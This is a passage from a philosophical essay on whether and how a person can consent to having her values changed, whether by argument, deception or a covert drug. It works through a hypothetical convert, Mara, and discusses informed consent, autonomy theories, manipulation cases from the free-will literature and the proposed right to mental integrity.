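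Faden and Beauchamp also distinguish two senses of informed consent. One is autonomous authorization, in which a person who understands what she is doing permits someone else to act. The other is effective consent, which satisfies the rules of an institution such as a hospital. A patient who signs a form she hasn't understood may give effective consent without autonomously authorizing anything. Mara's converters have no institutional rules to satisfy, so they would need her autonomous authorization. An encyclopedia article also called *Informed Consent* lists deciding in favour of a plan and authorizing it as separate elements, so Mara might decide that it would be good to become a utilitarian without authorizing anyone to make her one.

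Later writers disagree about whether the person must actually understand or whether a clear explanation is enough. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that she must understand what she is authorizing. Gopal Sreenivasan and others think a doctor has done his part if he gave the patient a real opportunity to understand. This seems fair to the doctor whose patient doesn't bother to listen, but if he notices that she has misunderstood a serious risk, he should surely try again. Likewise, a preacher who advertises his meeting honestly needn't quiz everyone at the door, but if he sees that Mara thinks she is at a Bible class, he should correct her.

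How much of this is necessary depends on the stakes. Nobody expects a long explanation before a routine blood test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the need for stricter standards of consent grows with an intervention's risk and impact, the extent to which it involves controversial values, and the practitioner's conflicts of interest. Nearly all of these factors are present to a high degree in a covert conversion.

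### Why argument needs no permission

An open conversion does too, so it is puzzling that the colleague could start talking without first asking for Mara's consent. His argument may change her life more than an operation would.

One explanation is that Mara keeps control when she hears an argument. She can decide whether to go on listening, what to check and how to reply, which gives her, during the influence, much of the protection that consent gives in advance. The drug changes her whatever she thinks of it, but the argument changes her only if she accepts the premises and sees that the conclusion follows. Breakey (2023) discusses the view that argument therefore persuades people only with their acceptance and consent. This can't be literally true, because nobody can choose to remain unconvinced by a proof she has just understood, and Mara may wish she had never heard the argument.

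She has that protection only if the other person argues fairly. In Breakey's example, Anna is arguing with Bob and knows facts that would lead him towards a pro-choice position. She thinks that position is mistaken and that the facts, though true, would mislead him, so she deliberately leaves them out. Bob has grounds for complaint even though everything Anna told him was accurate and relevant, because he can't check evidence that he doesn't know is missing. Mitchell et al. (2024) argue that online settings are especially conducive to wrongful uses of rational persuasion, and it is certainly easier online to show each person only the reasons that will persuade them.

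*Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy* offers some evidence that ordinary people care about being given reasons. In one scenario, someone sways the respondent not to vote for the mayor. Respondents found this less objectionable, less manipulative and more welcome when he offered reasons. Another scenario, about an app that promotes healthy eating, compared text messages containing reasons with subliminal pictures of food. That comparison can't show whether people mind the lack of reasons or the secrecy, because the pictures differ from the messages in both respects.

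A different explanation is that arguing is a practice we share. Everyone has learned something by being contradicted, and we would lose that benefit if every contradiction needed permission. Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, finds in Kant a kind of respect that involves offering one another reasons, pointing out errors and staying open to correction. But taking part in a practice doesn't mean agreeing to every instance of it. If Mara says that she doesn't want to discuss religion at work, the colleague should stop, even though people discuss religion all the time.

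The colleague may also be justified in starting without Mara's permission simply because he is free to speak, as she is free to walk away. He could hardly ask permission without starting to influence her, since "May I show you why God's commands can't be the foundation of ethics?" is already a small push. His freedom to speak explains why he may begin but not why his method is innocent, because the recruiting friend is free to talk to Mara too. Mara's control over her own response better distinguishes the colleague from the friend, who kept her from knowing what she was responding to.

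### When giving reasons is disrespectful

A persuader who needs no permission can still act badly. Tsai argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that giving someone reasons can insult her and intrude on her. *The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley, 2026) describes Tsai's main example. Claire has offers from law schools and philosophy PhD programmes, and a month to decide. Her father, Peter, wants her to choose law and doubts that she will think it through. That same evening he presents her with income statistics, placement data and testimonials, and he isn't open to changing his own mind. Tsai thinks three conditions together make Peter's behaviour paternalistic: he acts from distrust of her ability to gather and weigh evidence for her own good, he conveys that distrust to her, and he intrudes on her deliberation so that the decision is no longer fully hers.

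Galley replies that each of these comes in degrees. Anyone who tries to persuade you must think that you have missed something. If Peter had tentatively mentioned a single article and listened to Claire's answer, he would have shown a little distrust and intruded a little without doing anything objectionable. Galley therefore blames the flood of evidence, its timing and Peter's closed mind. This seems right about Peter, but Claire might want to reach her own view before hearing anyone else's, and even a tactful father could prevent that by offering his. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) locates the wrong in acting against the person's will, as he would then be doing. If so, Claire could remove the objection by asking for her father's opinion.

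Staying silent can also be insulting. Galley imagines David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation. He meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. David is eager to show her the evidence but decides she is incapable of weighing it, and says nothing. Galley thinks this is paternalistic because David substitutes his judgement for hers. A general rule against arguing with believers unless they ask might imply the same low opinion of them.

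Marshall's worry applies to more people than Tsai's. Many of us hold political beliefs, and some religious ones, partly because they keep us in a community, while also regarding them as evidence of our good judgement. A persuader who ignores what we would lose is insensitive, one who points out that we believe for the sake of our friends is uncivil, and one who quietly works around the problem is manipulative. Mara's colleague faces this choice if Mara's place in the parish depends on her faith. If he first introduces her to some friendly utilitarians, so that she would lose less by leaving the parish, he is being considerate but also beginning to resemble the recruiting friend.

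Marshall thinks that such disrespect is only prima facie and that good reasons often justify persuasion anyway. The colleague may owe Mara tact, or an apology for a clumsy remark about her friends, but it doesn't follow that he had to ask her permission before speaking.

### Four ways of agreeing in advance

Permission can do more to justify influence that doesn't leave Mara this kind of control, and its clearest form is explicit consent. A smoker who asks a hypnotist to remove her craving lets him change her desires without giving her reasons, which would otherwise be a serious intrusion. But she has agreed only to the removal of her craving. A hypnotist who also removed her belief in God would be acting without consent, and so would a therapist who used sessions about grief to turn a patient into a utilitarian. Not every effect can be described in advance. But a therapist who treats a devout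 patient's guilt may well weaken her religious values, and if he expects that, he should tell her at the start.

Implied consent relies on convention. When a nurse approaches with a syringe and the patient holds out an arm, both know what the gesture means. In the same way, people at a play accept that the actors will try to make them cry, and people who enter a debate accept attacks on their opinions. Mara accepted the preacher's stories by going to a meeting whose purpose she knew. She didn't accept recruitment by making a friend, because no convention gives friendship that meaning. (What she would have agreed to if asked is another matter, since hypothetical consent isn't something she gave.)

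Even a clear invitation to persuade has limits. Marshall imagines a man at a public booth with a sign that says the moon landing was a hoax and invites passers-by to change his mind. A skilled persuader takes apart his whole worldview, ignoring indications that this is devastating him. Marshall thinks the persuader could still be guilty of insensitivity, because the man may not have realised what he stood to lose.

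General consent permits influence without specifying what kind, as when someone says, "Change my mind by any means you like." Marshall allows that this might license even underhanded rhetorical tricks if the person is rational and fully understands the possible outcomes, but people seldom understand them fully. In another of his examples, your cousin is about to drive 200 miles to a white supremacist convention and invites you to try to stop him, so you hide his keys. He consented in a sense, but you might still owe him an apology.

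Bioethicists are similarly wary of patients giving doctors blanket consent. Yet since 2018, US federal rules have let people who give blood for one study authorize its use in future studies. The difference may be that donors can foresee roughly what researchers will do with the blood, and the research won't change the donors themselves. An open invitation from Mara could reasonably cover one-sided reading and stirring speeches, but it wouldn't cover the drug unless she had something like it in mind.

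The last form is advance consent that binds a later self. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens, and ordered them to ignore him if he begged for release. Ruhr University Bochum's *Psychiatric advance directives have more advantages than disadvantages* (2023) describes a modern equivalent for people with bipolar disorder. While well, they can ask doctors to admit them against their will if, for example, their partner notices certain behaviour. They can also list the treatments they accept and refuse. Doctors can normally compel treatment only when there is a risk of significant harm to health, and by then a manic person may already have spent a lot of money.

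Ulysses contracts are easiest to defend when the later self has lost the capacity to decide. *Steering clear of Akrasia* (2023), a review of these contracts, describes legal provisions in which patients give up the ability to object later if they lose that capacity. *How to Justify Enforcing a Ulysses Contract* (Davis, 2008) considers the harder case of a person who is still competent to refuse.

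Mara's contract would be the harder kind. Suppose that while still devout she signs a contract telling her priest to restore her faith by any means if she ever loses it. The later, utilitarian Mara disagrees with her earlier self, but she isn't ill or confused. Enforcing the contract would mean that with one signature she had permanently given up her claim over her own mind. There are precedents for refusing to enforce such agreements, since nobody can sell herself into slavery or join a clinical trial that she may never leave. The contract gives the priest a good reason to visit her and argue, but it doesn't permit him to drug her once she has told him to stop.

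### Consent and secrecy

Some methods of influence stop working once the target knows about them. Doctors who prescribe placebos commonly deceive their patients, and psychologists sometimes begin an experiment while the participant is still in the corridor, where she thinks she is waiting for a different experiment. Sissela Bok condemns both practices. Other bioethicists accept some deceptive studies, though some prominent bioethicists share her objection to placebos.

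An obvious remedy is to ask for consent to a kind of influence instead of each act. People who join placebo-controlled trials do something similar. They agree that they may not receive the treatment, and they don't learn at the time whether they did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many of them don't understand even this, so somebody has to check that people understand what they are agreeing to.

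The remedy works well for the selected facts. Suppose Mara is curious and tells her acquaintance, "For six months, send me the true reports most likely to loosen my faith, and don't tell me what you leave out." She now knows that he is influencing her, what he wants, and that he does it by choosing which facts to send. If he succeeded, it seems she would have no complaint.

It is harder to make the recruiting friend's influence consensual. Mara could agree to let one of the people she meets this year befriend her in order to recruit her. She would then know the aim and the general method, but not who was using it. She might spend the year suspecting everyone, or forget the agreement and feel betrayed when she found out. Still, she would be partly responsible, because she had agreed to it.

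Mara might agree to let somebody dose her water with the drug at some point in the next twelve months. She can withdraw if she has second thoughts, but once she has taken the drug, its effects may prevent her from having any. A right to withdraw protects her only as long as the influence hasn't changed the values she would use to decide whether to withdraw. To guard against this, she could appoint someone else, perhaps her sister, who knows the details and can stop the dosing on her behalf. With a safeguard like that, and a clear statement of the aim and the range of methods, consent to a kind of influence can reasonably substitute for consent to the particular act.

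A psychologist may keep quiet about what an experiment measures because people who know behave differently, and volunteers can accept that in advance. Such consent can't cover secrecy that has a different purpose. The recruiting friend keeps quiet at least partly because Mara would say no. If the friend asked for vaguer permission instead, she would only get a yes that Mara wouldn't give to an accurate description.

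### Consenting to values one has never held

Even if the influencer hides nothing, Mara may not know what she is agreeing to. The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses epistemic transformation, in which an experience teaches us something we could not have learned in any other way. In her example, retold in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people can tell you that a durian smells like dead rats, but you have to taste the fruit to know what it is like and how much you value it. Personal transformation changes a person's core preferences or goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* defines transformative experiences as those that radically change a person in both ways. Becoming a parent is a standard example.

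Becoming a utilitarian would clearly transform Mara personally. It is less clear how much about being a utilitarian she could learn only by becoming one. She can read utilitarian books and ask her colleague how he lives, but she probably can't know beforehand what it is like to break a promise made before God and feel only that she has calculated the consequences correctly.

Jacobs (2023) argues in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* that patients can't give informed consent to the transformative part of the therapy. Preliminary evidence suggests that psychedelic therapy can change patients' values and personalities. Patients need to understand a treatment to judge whether its likely outcome fits their values, but they can't know beforehand what this experience will be like or who they might be afterwards. Jacobs concludes that agreeing to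 the transformative part always involves a leap of faith.

Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, answers that patients often know enough to consent, because they know that they want to get out of their present condition and that the therapy is an effective way to do it. This is a good reply for someone with severe depression, but it hardly applies to Mara, who is content with her faith and has nothing to escape. If her faith had become a torment, she could consent on similar grounds, but only to ending the torment, not to utilitarianism in particular.

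Others say that consent is valid if the person knows how poor her understanding is and goes ahead anyway. Mara could say that she has no idea what it is like to be a utilitarian and would like to find out. This seems acceptable as long as her ignorance is unavoidable. Researchers can test a new drug with unknown side effects, but they must disclose any they know about. Likewise, someone who can better predict the result of a conversion must disclose more about it. Whoever offers to convert Mara must therefore tell her that she will probably break promises she now considers sacred, and that her parish may drop her.

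Mara could also proceed in stages, perhaps with a small dose or a month among utilitarians, and decide afresh each time. That would give her some of the missing experience. But her values would have shifted a little before each new decision, and she might eventually agree to something she would have refused at the start. She could set a limit in advance and ask her sister to enforce it, but then she would be using a Ulysses contract to bind a competent later self.

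Ignorance undermines a refusal less than it undermines a permission. A patient who turns down a safe operation because he has misunderstood the facts hasn't made an autonomous decision, yet under present medical practice doctors still may not operate on him against his will. If Mara refuses to be converted, she doesn't know what she is missing. That may be a good reason for her to reconsider, but it doesn't permit anyone to convert her without her consent.

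## When the convert approves of the new values

Suppose a man put the drug in Mara's water without asking her, and he is caught a year later. He doesn't apologise. He says, "Ask her." They tell Mara everything, and she says she is glad. She says she used to keep promises that hurt people, and she wouldn't go back if she could.

Her approval now can't do what her consent would have done then, if that is what he means. If a friend enters your novel in a competition without asking and you win, you may be delighted and tell him you don't mind that he didn't ask. You are then forgiving him, which would make no sense if he'd had your permission all along. Mara's case is worse, because this drug makes people glad they took it. If later approval counted as permission, anyone who owned such a drug could permit himself to do whatever he liked to anybody.

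He can also argue, more modestly, that Mara is a competent adult who knows her own life well, so if she sees nothing wrong with what happened, perhaps nothing was wrong. How much weight her judgment deserves depends partly on whether the values behind it are really hers.

### Values that fit together

On a structural theory of autonomy, a value is your own if it fits with your other current attitudes. Harry Frankfurt's version, which had difficulty with the case of Jones and the chip, asks whether you want to have the desires that move you. A smoker who wants to be rid of her craving doesn't fully own it, even when she gives in to it. Frankfurt adds that the approval must be wholehearted and the desire fairly well integrated with the rest of the person's mind. He wrote that, for the moral responsibility of someone who meets these conditions, "it really does not matter how he got that way".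 Mele quotes this remark in *Moral Responsibility* (2025) in order to reject it. Other structural theorists replace desires about desires with value judgements, long-term plans or the things a person cares about, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002).

All six Maras pass this test, but the theory has much in its favour. Nobody chooses the values she starts with, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* points out that if autonomy meant creating one's values from nothing, no one would have it. It would also be arrogant to tell a woman who has lived by her new faith for thirty years that it isn't hers because of something that happened one summer. Approval doesn't seem necessary for ownership, though, since Mara's temper is hers even if she is ashamed of it. Gerald Dworkin, who developed a similar theory, also treats independence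 from manipulation by others as part of self-rule. But once independence matters, we have to ask how someone came to endorse her values, and the theory is no longer purely structural.

### Ann, Beth and the dean

In 1995 Alfred Mele published a case meant to show that structure isn't enough to make a person's values her own. In Killmister's retelling, in *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation*, Ann and Beth are philosophers. Ann loves her work and spends such long hours on it that she has no time for other interests. Beth values a rounded life and limits her hours. The dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he secretly has someone manipulate her brain until her values and interests match Ann's exactly. Beth then throws herself into philosophy and drops her old interests to get more done. Mele calls the two women psychological twins. A structural theory implies that Beth's devotion is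 as much her own as Ann's is, but most people feel that it isn't.

Beth's case is harder than that of someone in a trance because she can still reflect. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, explains that reflection is unlikely to help her because the manipulators can make the new values so central that she uses them to judge everything else and rarely judges them. For example, she will judge her weekends by whether they help her philosophy, and rarely ask whether philosophy is worth the time.

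Historical theories therefore look at how a value arose. John Christman asks whether a person would feel alienated from a desire if she considered how she came to have it. If a hypnotist gave you a craving for cheesecake, and learning this made the craving feel foreign, it wouldn't be autonomous by this test. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), a reply to Mele, Christman says he hopes the model can also cover values and character traits.

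A thorough manipulator can beat this test by instilling approval of the process as well. The dean, for example, could have made Beth grateful to her brainwashers. Killmister partly defends Christman. If the manipulators changed only some of Beth's values, she can use the others to examine the new ones, and if she still accepts them, they have plausibly become hers. If they changed everything, we must either accept that the new values now make up her self or look for a hidden "true" Beth, which few of Christman's critics believe exists. Christman also requires that nothing inhibited the person's reflection, and his examples of what could inhibit it are uncontrollable rage, hallucinogenic drugs and a lack of minimal education. He mentions manipulation too, but doesn't say what counts as manipulation, which is what is in dispute in Beth's case.

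Mele's own solution doesn't depend on what Beth would feel. He says that a person isn't autonomous with respect to a value if she is compelled to have it, in a special sense with four conditions:

1. An outside influence gave her the value in a way that bypassed her capacity to reflect and judge.
2. She is practically unable to get rid of it or weaken it.
3. She didn't arrange the bypassing herself.
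4. She has no other values, and had none before, that would support her endorsing it, apart from values that are themselves compelled.

Beth meets all four conditions, and so does the drugged Mara if the drug is strong enough. Mara would not meet the third if she had arranged to take the drug, and she might not meet the fourth if the drug strengthened a concern for strangers she already had.

Neither the recruiting friend nor the acquaintance who sent the selected facts compels Mara in this sense. Mara thought about what they told her, and she can still change her mind. She seems to have a complaint against them, but it can't be that her values belong to someone else.

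### Sally, Chuck and Professor Plum

Philosophers of free will have many stories of people whose minds are reprogrammed, as Beth's was. Noggle calls this kind of reprogramming global manipulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* describes two cases from Mele. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he had mixed feelings about his cruelty, and he freely worked to get rid of them. Sally was one of the kindest people on earth until a team of psychologists erased the values that stood in the way and implanted Chuck's while she slept. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, so she examines it, finds that it fits her values perfectly, and kills him that afternoon. Many people who hold Chuck responsible for his murders don't hold Sally responsible for hers.

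These reactions are open to question. A reviewer of *Manipulated Agents* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sees a general problem in building definitions on readers' intuitions, and hard-line philosophers accept that Sally is responsible. John Martin Fischer thinks our reaction is really about her autonomy, which he doesn't consider necessary for responsibility. If he is right, the drugged Mara could be to blame for breaking a promise and still have lost something when she lost her faith.

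De Marco and Cyr also describe Natalie, who undergoes the same change as Sally because of a strange electromagnetic storm over her house. If Sally's new values aren't her own, Natalie's aren't either, but nobody has wronged Natalie. So a person can lose ownership of her values without being wronged. The befriended Mara may be the reverse case, wronged but still the owner of her values.

Derk Pereboom uses manipulation to argue that nobody is responsible for anything if determinism is true, that is, if the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. In each of his four cases, Professor Plum decides to kill White for selfish reasons:

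1. Neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum's reasoning strongly egoistic just before he decides.
2. They programmed him in advance to reason this way.
3. He grew up in an egoistic society that instilled the same tendencies in him.
4. He came to have them in the ordinary course of a deterministic world, with no manipulators involved.

Pereboom says that Plum isn't responsible in the first case and that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters, so he isn't responsible in the last one either. Michael McKenna starts from the last case, where Plum is an ordinary person. He argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that this Plum is responsible, so she should stay undecided about him, and therefore also about the Plum with the button in the first case.

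The same series of cases threatens any claim that the drug took Mara's values away from her. If nothing important changes between manipulation by neuroscientists and an ordinary childhood, either the drugged Mara owns her values or none of us owns ours. Fischer thinks something important changes after the first case. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, he holds that direct manipulation deprives Plum of ownership of the process behind his decision, but a design fixed at the start of his life doesn't. Fischer and Mark Ravizza explain this ownership as taking responsibility, which means seeing yourself as an agent whose choices have effects and as a fair target for praise and blame, and believing this on suitable evidence. This is a plausible place to draw the line, but it groups a childhood programmed by neuroscientists with an ordinary one.

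### Why upbringing might be different

Mara's religious ethic had a history too, and Mele accepts that some upbringings compel people's convictions. His example is a child whose parents describe hell so vividly that she can never afterwards question God's existence. Killmister argues that his conditions also apply to what good parents do. In her example, Julie's parents taught her when she was very small that a woman's worth doesn't depend on her looks, and she can't now shake the conviction. When her partner tells her that he would find her more attractive with larger breasts, she leaves him. She finds her conviction reasonable when she examines it, but her parents also instilled her respect for reasons. Mele therefore seems committed to saying that this upbringing leaves Julie without autonomy.

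One difference between Julie and Beth might be the ability to revise their values. Good parents give a child the means to criticise what they taught her, and Mara used those means when she listened to her colleague. The child terrified of hell can't criticise what she was taught. Beth presumably could, but she has no motive to, given her new values. So if this ability is to distinguish Julie from Beth, it has to be one that a person has some prospect of using.

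Gradualness doesn't distinguish upbringing from the case of the selected facts, which also arrived month after month. McKenna points out that some new parents and religious converts report radical changes that they neither foresaw nor controlled. We don't usually tell a father that his love for his daughter isn't his because it began in one afternoon. Slowness probably matters only because it gives people time to object on the basis of the values they already have.

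That suggests looking at what was there before. Mele's strongest cases involve people like Sally, who had long-standing values that she was responsible for having, and that ruled out even wanting to do what she now does. A small child has no such system for her parents to overwrite. McKenna infers that for a child's first responsible acts it doesn't matter where the values came from, since having them is "dumb luck" either way. Mele replies with Mickey, a nice little boy who receives a rascal's values overnight and is gleefully unkind to someone the next morning. It seems unfair to blame Mickey, partly because he had already begun to shape the values that somebody erased. If so, a method that would be innocent with a newborn may not be innocent with a six-year-old, let alone with Mara. (Whether it is innocent to choose the values of a newly made mind is a separate problem.)

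### How much approval tells us

Even if we can't settle who owns the new values, we can ask what Mara's approval is evidence of. Call a conversion good or bad by any standard you like, and suppose that before hearing from her we think the two equally likely. Her being glad should change our minds only if good conversions produce gladness more often than bad ones do:

odds after hearing she is glad = odds before × (chance of gladness if good ÷ chance of gladness if bad)

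Suppose that a year after open argument, 80% of people with good conversions are still glad, but only 40% of people with bad ones, because the others have noticed what was wrong. Mara's gladness then doubles the odds that her conversion was good, raising the probability from one half to two thirds. Suppose also that 99% of people are glad after the drug, whatever values it installed. More people are glad after the drug than after argument, but their gladness is equally likely whether the conversion was good or bad, so it doesn't change the odds that the drug did them good.

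Asking Mara for her reasons won't help much. Killmister retells an anecdote from Albert Moll's study of hypnosis, in which Moll told a hypnotised man to wrap a flower-pot in a cloth when he woke, put it on a sofa and bow to it three times. The man did so, then explained that the plant had looked cold, that the sofa was near the fire, and that he had bowed because he was pleased with his bright idea. The drugged Mara will give better reasons than that, since good arguments for utilitarianism are easy to find. Andrea Westlund holds that self-governing people are ready to answer for their choices in an open-ended exchange of reasons, and that someone who merely defers to the Bible is not ready to do this. By that standard, the drugged Mara might count as more autonomous than the devout woman she replaced. Killmister replies that people often have nothing further to say about their deepest convictions.

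Cases between the drug and the argument differ by degree. New friends make people happy whether they meet in a utilitarian group, a strict sect or a chess club. We should therefore discount a good part of the befriended Mara's contentment as evidence for her new values, but not all of it, because she could have found the group's ideas unbearable and left.

### Approval the method didn't produce

A convert's approval deserves more weight in some cases. If the drug left some of Mara's old attachments alone, she can use them to judge the ones it changed. If the drug wore off and Mara, devout again, said that the year had done her good, that would be strong evidence, since she would be judging by the standards the drug had suppressed. It also matters whether she knows about the drug, because until she does, she can't be approving of what the man did to her, only of her life.

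The Mara who was befriended could be angry with her friend and still think utilitarianism is true. If she then spends ten years reading the critics and keeps her view, it would be strange to deny that it is now hers. Weimer would probably disagree, because he thinks autonomy requires both a suitable origin and continuing control. His example of lost control is Mele's Alice, an addiction specialist who deliberately makes herself a heroin addict for research, later decides to stop, and can't. But even if ten years of reading critics can make up for a bad origin, the friend still deceived Mara and can't take credit for the work she later did to make the values her own.

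### Learning to like what one has

Approval can also be suspect when nobody meant to produce it. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that shrink to fit a person's options. If women in a village can't own land and say they don't want any, their contentment is weak evidence that the rule is fair, because they might have learned to be content with almost any rule.

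In Killmister's example, Meredith hears the same remark from her partner as Julie did and decides to have breast implants. She may fully approve of the beauty norms behind her decision. Natalie Stoljar would deny that the choice is autonomous if those norms are false or oppressive. Killmister objects that this relabels the problem without explaining how such norms interfere with governing oneself. She prefers to ask how autonomous Meredith is, based on how well Meredith understands the operation, whether she has considered it in light of her other commitments, and whether her decision comes from that reflection. This is less insulting than telling Meredith that she doesn't know her own mind. Adapting is also often sensible and needn't involve deception, as when a dancer injures her knee and comes to love teaching.

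We can check the preference by asking whether it would survive if the lost option came back. Suppose Mara's parish drops her when her faith weakens, leaving the utilitarians as her only company. Her fondness for their ideas would count for more if she still preferred them after the parish offered to take her back. We should be even more suspicious if the friend who recruited her helped cause the break with the parish.

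### The earlier Mara

So far we have considered only the converted Mara's view, but the woman the man drugged was devout and would have been appalled by the change. Some theories tie self-government to the plans and commitments that unite a person's earlier and later selves. The devout Mara had such plans, and the drug ended them.

The man would be making a poor excuse if he said that this woman is no longer around to complain. If you rob someone who then loses his memory, you have still robbed him. If you also caused the memory loss, his not minding is part of the damage.

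It is harder to explain why the earlier Mara has no similar complaint against her colleague, whose argument ended the same plans. She can't be entitled to stay as she is, or every twenty-year-old could forbid her middle-aged self from changing her mind. But when the colleague argued with her, the devout Mara could answer him. She judged his premises by what she then believed and cared about, and some of those concerns, such as her pity for people in need, may have persuaded her. With the drug, her values had no influence on what replaced them.

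This complaint doesn't depend on the earlier values being good. De Marco and Cyr mention a version of Mele's story in which the manipulators give Chuck Sally's gentle character, and he goes on to do charitable things he would never have considered before. Many people would give him no credit for them, just as they don't blame Sally for the murder. Everyone else is better off after the change, and Chuck says he is too. Few people will feel sorry for the old Chuck, but he had no more say in the change than Sally did.

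## Is there a right against having one's mind changed covertly?

Everyone may have a right that others not tamper with their minds. Philosophers and lawyers call this the right to mental integrity, usually meaning a right against significant interference with one's mind without one's consent. Chuck can't complain that the change made him worse, but he might have a complaint based on this right.

Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argued for something like this right in a 2014 article, "Crimes Against Minds". They found it odd that cutting off someone's hair can be a crime when deliberately making that person suffer mentally often isn't. They proposed a human right to mental self-determination and a new criminal offence of severely interfering with another person's mind. According to Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen's *The Right to Personal Integrity* (2025), the proposed duty forbids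 undermining a person's control over her mind or exploiting mental weaknesses she already has. Their examples include a restaurant that spikes drinks with an appetite stimulant and an online shop that uses subliminal images. The drug would undermine Mara's control, and if the recruiting friend chose her because she was lonely, the friend may have exploited a weakness.

Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, sort the arguments for such a right into appeals to intuition, to consistency with the right over the body, and to new technology. They take no stand on whether these arguments succeed. They also discuss only a legal right, though they think some of the arguments could support a moral one. Put together, the arguments run roughly like this:

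1. Everyone has a right against significant interference with their body without their consent.
2. Whatever justifies that right also supports a similar right over the mind.
3. Some interference with the mind wrongs people in a way that a right over the body can't explain.
4. So everyone has a moral right against significant interference with their mind without their consent.
5. The law can usefully enforce this right, so it should recognise it.

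Few people reject premise 1. If an intruder creeps into your bedroom and injects you with sterile saline that has no effect on you, he wrongs you more seriously than if he had only stood there.

Whether premise 2 holds depends on what justifies the right over the body. Some philosophers say that we own ourselves. Others say that we have authority over ourselves as a state has authority over its territory, or that the right protects our interest in running our own lives. Each of these justifications seems to apply to the mind at least as well as to the body. On some theories, the self is the mind and the body only houses it, so self-ownership would support a right over the mind even more strongly.

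This is a good argument for some right over the mind, but it doesn't establish how far the right extends. We would lose little if other people left our bodies alone for most of the day, but we would never learn a language if they left our minds alone to the same degree.

Douglas and Forsberg support premise 3 by comparing two well-meaning baristas. One slips a mild antidepressant into a sad customer's coffee, and the other slips a mild asthma medicine into a wheezy customer's coffee. Both drugs wear off within hours and interfere with the body to about the same degree, but giving the antidepressant seems worse, or at least wrong in a further way. Hypnotising people against their will also seems wrong, even though it hardly interferes with their bodies.

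### Lucien's gloom

Douglas (2024) defends premise 3 at greater length in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*. In his example, your housemate Lucien has been gloomy and won't see a counsellor. While he sleeps, you put electrodes on his head and pass a small current through the mood centres of his brain. He feels much better for a week. The current has no other effects, and you knew it would have none. You still seem to have wronged him.

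You gave Lucien no chance to refuse, but that can't be the whole explanation. You can compliment a stranger on his clothes without giving him a chance to refuse, and that changes his mental states too. Lucien was entitled to refuse only because he already had some right against what you did. To find out which right it was, Douglas changes the story to rule out one candidate after another:

- A brain tumour causes the gloom, and Lucien can't do anything about it. You haven't reduced his control over his mood, because he had none.
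- A barista causes the gloom by spiking Lucien's coffee. You haven't made his mood less independent of other people, because it was already the barista's doing.
- The barista's drug makes Lucien gloomy only in dreams in which he lies on his back and watches clouds, and he never remembers them. When you make these dreams less gloomy, you don't interfere with any reasoning or choice.
- The current changes Lucien's brain just as much but has no effect on his mind. This seems less serious than changing his dreams, or wrong in a different way, so the bodily interference can't be all that was wrong with changing them.

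Douglas concludes that a right against mental interference best explains the wrong that remains.

The argument becomes less convincing as the cases become stranger. Many people will have no firm opinion about making a dream happier when nobody will remember it, and those who object may be objecting to a housemate who sneaks around at night with electrodes. The case where the current doesn't affect the mind partly answers this worry, because the housemate sneaks around in that case too. But Mara's claim doesn't depend on the dream cases. She used her old values to reason and choose all day, so even the narrower rights that Douglas finds insufficient for Lucien would give her a claim against the man with the drug.

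### A moral right and a legal one

You have a moral right, in Douglas's sense, if someone owes you a pro tanto duty, whether or not a court would enforce it. A treaty can create a legal right but can hardly create a moral one. Premise 5 therefore needs its own defence, which involves technology.

People once thought that the law didn't need to protect the mind because nobody could interfere with it. Bublitz and Merkel allow that this may have been reasonable in the 1940s. A better objection today is that most ways of interfering with the mind involve the body, which the law already protects. Douglas and Forsberg answer with the example of a housemate who notices that your leg is sore after a half-marathon. While you sleep, she holds magnets just above your scalp, which dulls the pain for days. She never touches you, so a law against unwanted touching would be poorly suited to her case. Douglas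 and Forsberg also suggest that brain imaging may make changes in people's mental states easier to prove.

A scan might one day show what the drug did to Mara, but it couldn't show why a woman befriended her. A court would have to investigate the friend's motives, and a law that allowed this would make many honest people nervous about making friends. So Mara could have a moral right against the recruiting friend that it would be unwise to enforce by law.

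### Too broad or too narrow

The neuroethicist Andrea Lavazza defines mental integrity as a person's mastery of their mental states and brain data, so that without their consent nobody may read, spread or alter these to condition them in any way. Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, calls this the broadest definition in the literature. Taken literally, it would require Mara's colleague to get her consent before arguing with her.

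In *Neurorights in question*, Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel (2024) object that under definitions like this, people violate the right all the time, which trivialises the harms it is supposed to prevent. They also think the right adds nothing, because existing concepts such as autonomy, manipulation, privacy, bodily rights and the exploitation of vulnerable people explain what is wrong in most cases. They recommend either using those concepts or defining the right much more narrowly. Two further complaints are that talk of rights makes people too confident in consent, and that the proposed right often conflates changing a mind with reading one.

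The objection about breadth clearly holds against Lavazza's definition, but the objection that the right adds nothing is less convincing. Douglas describes a devious neuroscientist who uses brain stimulation to alter someone's beliefs. If she gives him a true belief that fits his evidence, she may not have manipulated him on Noggle's account, but she has surely wronged him. Autonomy doesn't by itself explain that wrong, because it is a value, and we would still have to say what duty she owed him.

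A defender of the right can say that consent removes only one objection. If Mara agrees to take the drug, nobody infringes her right by giving it to her, but taking it may still be a terrible idea.

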